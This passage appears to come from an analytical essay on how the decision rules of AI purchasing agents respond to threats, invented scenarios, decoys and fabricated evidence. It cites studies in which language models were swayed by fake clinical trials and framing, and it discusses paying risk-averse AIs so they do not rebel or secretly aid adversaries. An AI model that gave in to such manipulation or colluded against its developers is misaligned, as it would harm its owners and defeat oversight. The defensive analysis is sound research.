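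The stranger's threat, however, is consistent with all the data. If "plausible" means "not ruled out by the evidence", the threat belongs on the list, and a maximin agent has to pay. An agent that has a set of priors and ranks options by their lowest expected payoff faces the same problem. It pays if even one of its priors gives the threat a probability above 5 × 10⁻¹⁵, and evidence that rules out a probability of 10⁻⁹ would be hard to find. A developer who leaves the threat out because it is absurd is therefore using a probability cutoff without stating a number.

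Developers could instead require a known mechanism, or some evidence besides the stranger's word. This rule would exclude the magic powers and include a boiler explosion, and no one would have to estimate a probability of one in a billion. It is probably the best defense of treating "plausible" as a separate idea from "probable". But the rule would also exclude new dangers whose mechanisms nobody yet understands, which are the ones advocates of robust satisficing most want to prepare for.

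Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent has an explicit cutoff, set by its level of pessimism, β. If the threat has a probability of 10⁻⁹ and the other models account for the rest, the agent plans for the threat only if β is at least 0.999999999.

An explicit cutoff is easier to test, because developers can change it by a factor of ten and see whether the agent's choice changes. An unstated cutoff also has a larger effect when the agent counts scenarios, because adding the threat to the list raises its weight from zero to that of a normal year.

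### Unlikely catastrophes that are real

An agent that ignores everything improbable can easily refuse the stranger, but it will also ignore some real dangers. Intuition is a poor guide to which risks are negligible. Wilkinson cites an experiment in which many people judged an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm to be no worse than a safe one. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

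Suppose an engineer asks the factory's agent to pay 5 for a boiler inspection. Without the inspection, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of an explosion that costs 1 million. The expected loss is 100, so the inspection is well worth the money. The table shows how several designs respond to the engineer and the stranger. The numbers in parentheses are the expected losses that each design calculates.

| Design | Stranger: 10¹⁵ at one in a billion | Engineer: 1 million at one in 10,000 |
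|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Pays (1 million) | Pays (100) |
| Expected value, losses capped at 10,000 | Refuses (0.00001) | Refuses (1) |
| Expected value, losses capped at 1 million | Refuses (0.001) | Pays (100) |
| Expected value, ignoring probabilities below one in a million | Refuses (0) | Pays (100) |
| Expected value, probability of a loss L capped at 1/L | Refuses (1) | Refuses (1) |
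| Scenarios with a payoff of at least 50, danger included | Tie | Tie |

Counting scenarios doesn't distinguish the engineer's case from the stranger's, because the payoffs are the same in both and fall on the same side of the threshold. A developer could include the explosion in the set of scenarios and exclude the threat, but the developer would then be making the distinction, and the agent's own count would still be tied.

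With any limit on losses between 50,000 and 5 billion ($50 million to $5 trillion), the agent pays the engineer and refuses the stranger. The developers of a purchasing agent can therefore set the limit above the worst damage a factory could cause and still have the agent ignore anyone who threatens the universe. A probability cutoff also works over a wide range, between one in a billion and one in 10,000.

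An agent has much less room when its decisions could affect a pandemic or the long-term future. *Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again* gives a version of the mugging without magic, based on plausible facts about humanity's future and the minute chance that an everyday action changes it. If this mugger and a scientist with a real warning are both talking about the survival of humanity, no limit on the size of the stakes will distinguish them. The agent has to compare the evidence for the two claims, which requires reasonably accurate small probabilities.

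Small risks also add up. Suppose an agent ignores probabilities below one in a million, and each of its decisions has a 1 in 2 million chance of starting a fire. If it makes a million decisions a year, the chance of at least one fire that year is about 39%, but the agent treats the risk from each decision as zero. Applying the cutoff to the whole year's policy avoids this problem.

Razdan answers the charge of neglect by arguing that most catastrophic risks are far more probable than the failure of a well-designed system. For the rest, Razdan suggests specialized safety analyses that run outside the agent's everyday decisions and use different thresholds. Engineers already work this way, and they can set the boiler's inspection schedule in advance and give the agent no option to skip an inspection to save 5.

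## Which design is easier to manipulate

The engineer who asked for a boiler inspection and the stranger who demanded $5,000 both described an unlikely disaster. The boiler might explode whatever the agent believes, but the stranger made up the threat to get the money. A design can handle honest warnings about unlikely disasters well and still be easy to exploit with invented ones, so ease of manipulation is a second difference between the designs.

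Manipulation here means changing an agent's choice by changing its inputs, such as claims, offers, threats or the list of options, rather than the facts it cares about. A supplier who forges a forecast of shortages is manipulating the agent. Cutting the price of a contract is competition, because the price is a fact the agent cares about. A threat counts as manipulation even if the person making it would carry it out, because they make it only to change what the agent does.

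### What a threat can extract

Suppose the agent has signed contract B, and the stranger again threatens a loss of 10¹⁵ thousand dollars. The agent thinks this loss has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening. This time, the stranger demands as much as the agent will pay.

| Rule | Largest payment, in thousands of dollars |
|---|---|
| Expected value | 1 million |
| Expected value, losses capped at 1 million | 0.001 |
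| Constant absolute risk aversion, α = 0.01 per thousand dollars | All but about 2,072 of the 10¹⁵ |
| Maximin, threat on the list | Almost 10¹⁵ |
| Minimax regret, threat on the list | About half of 10¹⁵ |
| Scenarios with a payoff of at least 50, three or more threats on the list | 12 |

An expected value maximizer is easiest to manipulate by exaggerating the stakes. The stranger can easily add a zero to the threat, and this multiplies the payment by ten unless the agent's probability falls just as fast. In ordinary business, small shifts in probability matter more. The agent would normally buy at the market price, but the supplier of contract B can win its business by raising the agent's estimate of a severe shortage from 5% to a little over 9%, perhaps with a single forged market report.

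The risk-averse agent does much worse because its utility has no lower limit. For a large threatened loss L, the most it will pay is the amount d at which e^(0.01d) = 10⁻⁹ × e^(0.01L). That gives d = L − 100 × ln(10⁹), or about L − 2,072. The agent would therefore pay up to $7.9 million to avert a one-in-a-billion threat to cost the factory $10 million.

A manipulator can change a maximin agent's choice by adding one bad case to the list of cases it considers. The agent will pay as much to avoid that case when its chance is one in a billion as when it is one in ten. Bales calls this kind of weakness quasi-exploitation. The added case only has to be worse than the worst case of the alternative. Of the three original contracts, a maximin agent prefers C, whose worst payoff is 40, to B, whose worst is 30. If B's supplier persuades it that C might save only 29 in some strange year, it signs B.

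### Adding scenarios to the list

Scenario counting limits how much a threat can extract, but it gives a lot of influence to anyone who can add scenarios. With one threat on the list, paying $5,000 and refusing tied at three scenarios out of five. Suppose the stranger then says that an accomplice will cause a separate disaster unless the agent pays, and that one payment will satisfy them both. Paying is now good enough in four scenarios out of six: both threat scenarios and scenarios 1 and 2. Refusing is still good enough in only three, so the agent pays.

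A third invented threat raises the maximum the stranger can extort to $12,000. Further threats don't raise it, because a larger payment would take the agent's payoff below its threshold of 50 even in the scenarios where the threat is real. An extorter can therefore take only what this agent has above its threshold.

A broker can use the same trick to sell contracts without making a threat. Suppose the broker earns a fee on market purchases and suggests two more scenarios, in which B's supplier goes bankrupt in a mild summer or in a mild winter. Option A saves 100 in both and B saves nothing. A is then good enough in four scenarios out of six and B in three, so the agent buys at the market price. The broker's suggestions look like careful risk analysis and may be true. Dividing the bankruptcy into two seasons would not sway an expected value maximizer.

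### Decoys, thresholds and estimates

Regret rules are vulnerable to extra options. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) defines a decoy as an option that is worse than one of two original options but not worse than the other. The attraction effect occurs when adding the decoy reverses the choice between the original two.

A decoy of that kind has no effect on a regret rule. If another option is at least as good in every scenario, the decoy never raises the best available payoff, so every regret stays the same. To change the regrets, a manipulator has to offer something that beats every other option in at least one scenario, as contract H did in a normal year and in a severe shortage. H made the agent switch from B to A under a regret threshold of 40. The broker could even have someone offer H as a binding contract, because the agent would not accept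 it.

Developers can prevent this by measuring regret against a fixed list of reference options that outsiders cannot extend. But that amounts to setting a separate fixed threshold for each scenario.

Extra options do no harm under a fixed threshold, so the most effective way to manipulate the agent is to change the threshold. If the factory's lender requires a saving of 50, the agent signs B. A supplier who convinces the agent that the lender requires only 40 can sell it C, and a broker who convinces it that the lender requires 80 can get it to buy at the market price. Misreporting payoffs close to the threshold can also matter. B only just reaches 50 in scenario 3, so a rumor that lowers B's saving there by 1% creates a tie with A, while a lie that doubles A's savings in a cheap year changes nothing. The threshold is at least easy to protect, because it is one number that the owner can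 set and lock.

An info-gap agent is easiest to manipulate for whoever supplies its best estimate. At an estimate of 10% off-peak use and a requirement of 40, contract Y tolerates an error of 2.5 and contract W tolerates 2.3. If the estimate is lowered to 9.8%, W tolerates 2.5 and Y tolerates 2.3, so the agent signs W. With a quantilizer, someone who controls the ranking can make a bad plan at most 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution. A manipulator can do more by changing the distribution itself. If they plant enough records that buyers appear to pay strangers once in 100 encounters instead of once in 10,000, a 0.1-quantilizer may pay 10% of the time.

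### Outside bidders for a risk-averse AI

If developers can buy a risk-averse AI's cooperation with a small wage, an outsider might offer a larger one. Thornley and MacAskill reply in the Forethought paper that such an AI cares more about an offer's credibility than its size. It has reason to trust developers who have made public commitments and kept them, but an outsider's offer may be a test, or the outsider may not pay. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that the developers will pay it $394 and a 50% chance that an outsider will give it the whole universe. With α at 0.01 per dollar, it chooses the developers' offer, by the same calculation that keeps it from rebelling. A risk-neutral AI would choose the outsider's offer even if the chance of receiving the universe were very small.

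Under the reply, leverage comes from an offer's credibility rather than its size, and outsiders can make their offers more credible by paying in advance. An AI that expects only a 51% chance of receiving a $394 wage values that wage at about $69, so it would give it up for $70 in hand. If it were 99% sure of receiving $800, the outsider would have to hand over about $457. Developers who want to keep the AI's loyalty therefore need a strong record of paying.

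Critics object that adversaries could still steer these AIs with threats. Suppose an adversary threatens to destroy an AI's data centers, and with them everything it owns, unless it secretly helps. An AI this averse to catastrophe might give in. Defenders answer that the AI mainly wants to avoid a catastrophe with nothing to offset it, and that its developers can watch it more closely than an adversary can. Say the chance of an attack is 20% if the AI refuses and 10% if it helps. If it refuses, it keeps its wages and has a 30% chance of failing to offset the damage from an attack. If it helps, the developers will probably catch it and stop paying it, which raises that chance of failure to 90%. The risk of a catastrophe with nothing to offset it is therefore 6% if the AI refuses and 9% if it helps, so it refuses.

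If nothing the AI could buy would offset the damage from an attack, helping is better because it halves the risk. This is true even if helping only lowers the chance of attack from two in a billion to one in a billion. Developers could promise the AI extra pay for reporting threats, but that works only if the AI can use the money to buy something that makes up for the harm. The defense is therefore much stronger against bribes than against threats.

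### Hypotheses with agents inside them

A manipulator might not have to send the agent anything. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues that strategic agents could steer the universal prior of Solomonoff induction, which favors short programs. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* is a plain exposition of the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

- A very short program can describe a large, orderly universe in which intelligent life evolves.
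- Beings who discover that their universe has simple physics will realize that their behavior affects the predictions of anyone using this prior.
- If they want influence elsewhere, they can reproduce what some outside agent observes. Their hypothesis keeps its weight as long as its predictions come true.
- When that agent faces an important decision, they can make a false prediction that pushes it toward the choice they want.

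In *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"*, Christiano concedes that the original post was unclear. He retells it from the viewpoint of a civilization that comes to believe it exists in the imagination of someone thinking about the prior.

*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* calls the agent's universe Predictoria and the manipulators' universe Adversaria. The manipulators run many simulations of Predictoria and interfere just after important decisions. An agent that might be in one of those simulations has reason to fear punishment for choices the manipulators dislike. The hypothesis that the agent is in the real Predictoria has to specify where its sensors are among the planets, stars and dust clouds of that universe. The hypothesis that it is in a simulation has to specify Adversaria's physics, but it needs less information to locate the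 agent, because the manipulators would simulate only decision-makers.

One reply, in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, is that nobody can compute the universal prior, so beings inside a computable universe can't use it themselves or exactly simulate anyone who does. Other critics point out that these beings could not tell which part of their world someone was reading as a prediction, so they would not know how to falsify it. Adversaria would also need to produce intelligent life fairly early, and its inhabitants would need to have enormous computing power and care about other universes. Each important decision that passes without interference is evidence against the hypothesis, although it may build up slowly. The post about Predictoria takes the argument seriously but still concludes that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice.

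A set of priors can make the problem worse. Suppose the agent is choosing between contract B, worth 62 on ordinary hypotheses, and contract C, worth 40 on every hypothesis. Under a hostile hypothesis with a probability of 1%, signing B would lose 1,000. An expected value maximizer now values B at 0.99 × 62 − 0.01 × 1,000, or about 51, and still signs it. It would switch to C only if the hypothetical loss were more than about 2,138. An agent that judges each contract by its worst expected payoff signs C as soon as it admits the hostile hypothesis to its set, because B's worst expected payoff is then −1,000.

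Cohen and Hutter's agent limits this veto by ignoring the least probable hypotheses and by turning to its mentor when every plan looks terrible. A hostile hypothesis that predicted terrible results from every plan would only make the agent ask for help. One that predicted them from every plan but one could still steer the agent to the remaining plan, unless another hypothesis in the set predicted terrible results from that plan too. Counting priors removes the veto, but then a manipulator would benefit from having many versions of the hostile hypothesis in the set.

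### How far people can steer language models

Today's language-model agents generally don't compute any of these rules. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) tested 28 models on the St Petersburg game, whose expected payout is infinite. Most bid small amounts to play, so they were evidently not maximizing expected money. Persuasion experiments therefore measure how easily these models change their choices, whatever process produces those choices.

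False evidence can be very effective at manipulating a model's choices. *Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash on recommending skincare products. When a famous brand and an invented one had identical specifications, the models picked the invented one about 4% of the time. Adding a fabricated clinical trial to the invented brand's description raised this to 73% (55% for Claude, 69% for GPT and 99% for Gemini), as much as a 15.3% price cut would have. Claims of scarcity and other sales pressure raised it only to 10–13%. Stronger fabrications lowered Claude's rate to 9% but raised GPT's to 93%.

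True statements can also sway a model through their wording. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, added a sentence to one of two otherwise matched products and raised that product's price until models chose it only half the time. Over 113,472 trials, they compared cues such as an expert's recommendation and a claim that only a few items were left. They also described the same return rate as "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" for one product and "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" for the other. The table gives the percentage price increase that canceled out each cue for headphones.

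| Model | Keep instead of return | Expert recommendation | Number-one best-seller | Only a few left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.3 | 19.8 | 21.4 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.6 | 8.4 | 14.0 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet | 7.6 | 1.6 | 8.0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0 | 14.0 | 15.1 | 0 |
| Jev | 0 | 1.5 | 15.4 | 0.3 |

The model Jev returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. Buecheler and colleagues warn that a model may get a low figure because it is very sensitive to price, rather than because the cue doesn't affect it. They tested only six pairs of products in each of two categories.

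Extra options have a smaller effect. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) gave Jev classification tasks and added one option at a time. On banking questions, adding an irrelevant or merely similar option changed its top choice in 5% to 6% of cases, and adding a paraphrase of the leading wrong answer changed it in 15%. When the original choice was close, these rates were 14% to 16% and 31%. Random variation between runs may explain some of the changes. An option similar to the wrong answer took probability away from that answer, so there was no attraction effect. Scoring each option separately made the scores almost independent of the other options but lowered accuracy by 8.7 percentage points.

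Other experiments suggest that agents are more easily influenced than people. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), 17 models made shopping choices in more than 80,000 trials, and their responses to ratings, prices and nudges were often 3 to 10 times as strong as people's. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025) found that models were hypersensitive, compared with people, to default options, suggestions and highlighted information. All 13 language-model negotiators in *TERMS-Bench* (2026) did worse when they could see the other side's cues, conceding too much to warmth and behaving erratically under pressure. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026), agents negotiated meeting times. Lying raised the liar's result by 0.28 to 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, while failed deals largely canceled the gains from threats.

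None of these experiments compared explicit decision rules, so they can't show that a maximizer is easier to manipulate than a satisficer. Most of the models tested are also well behind today's best. The experiments do show that a rule may receive bad estimates if a language model supplies them. A fabricated trial would influence any agent that believed it, whichever rule it used. Changing "return" to "keep" shouldn't affect any of the rules directly, because the payoffs are the same, but it could still distort the estimates they use.

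The effect of a distorted estimate then depends on the decision rule. If flattering wording raised the agent's estimates of B by a fifth, B's expected saving would rise from 62 to 74.4 and overtake A's 73, so an expected value maximizer would switch to B. The same exaggeration about C would not change a count of scenarios with a payoff of at least 50, because C's payoff would rise only from 40 to 48. Exaggerating by a quarter would bring C to exactly 50 in all four scenarios, and an agent using that count would sign it.

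### Defenses that any design can use

An agent known to refuse all threats gives strangers little reason to make them. Suppose an agent receives 100 demands a year and pays $5,000 each time, losing $500,000. If refusing would cut the demands to two, one of which ended in $200,000 of damage, refusing would be cheaper. An expected value maximizer can work this out by comparing policies instead of single payments. A maximin agent wouldn't reach the same conclusion, because its worst case includes a stranger whom no policy deters, so developers would have to add refusal as a separate rule.

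A policy of ignoring threats must still let the agent listen to warnings. A useful way to tell them apart is to ask whether the harm would happen even if the agent had no way to respond. A boiler that someone warns the agent about might explode anyway, but a stranger who threatens the agent for money would have no reason to attack if it couldn't pay.

This defense is harder to apply to Christiano's argument. In the discussion of Adversaria, one commenter suggests that simulators would not bother trying to influence an agent that never did what they wanted. Another replies that an agent needs beliefs before it can choose, and that a hostile hypothesis seems to the agent like any other belief about the world.

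If an agent refuses to give in to a threat, the threat can also be carried out. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, explore a way to make that harmless. If a rival might threaten to spend $100 on advertisements attacking a business, the owner can have the agent care as much about the rival burning $100 as about the advertisements. The rival can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success, but the owner loses nothing if the rival carries out the threat. Unlike a commitment never to give in, this leaves the rival no worse off. It works only if the rival believes the agent has the extra goal, and it does not stop the agent from giving in.

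Oesterheld and colleagues tested four ways of creating such a goal on 101 scenarios. Fine-tuning the model or using a three-step procedure worked much better than only describing the goal in a prompt. In the three-step procedure, the model is prompted first to detect the substitute threat, then to translate it into the ordinary threat, and finally to respond, with no mention of the substitute in the last prompt. This procedure had the fewest side effects, because the agent handles everything else as it normally would.

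Checking sources protects against false claims under any decision rule. Chu and Hou advise it for platforms that use models to recommend products. For the factory, the agent could get the lender's requirement directly from the lender and ignore any clinical trial or market forecast that it finds only in the seller's description. Developers can also limit who may change each input. A supplier needs to submit offers but doesn't need to edit the threshold, the list of scenarios or the trusted distribution. Source checks do less against selective framing, since every statement may be true.

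Deferring to a person helps when the agent can't verify a claim, but manipulators can target the person too. They can send so many alarming claims that the person stops reading them, or word a claim so that the agent's summary repeats their framing. The agent should pass on the original message and its source, and say which input changed its choice. If a factory manager sees that the agent proposes switching contracts because of two bankruptcy scenarios from a broker, the manager can ask who pays the broker.
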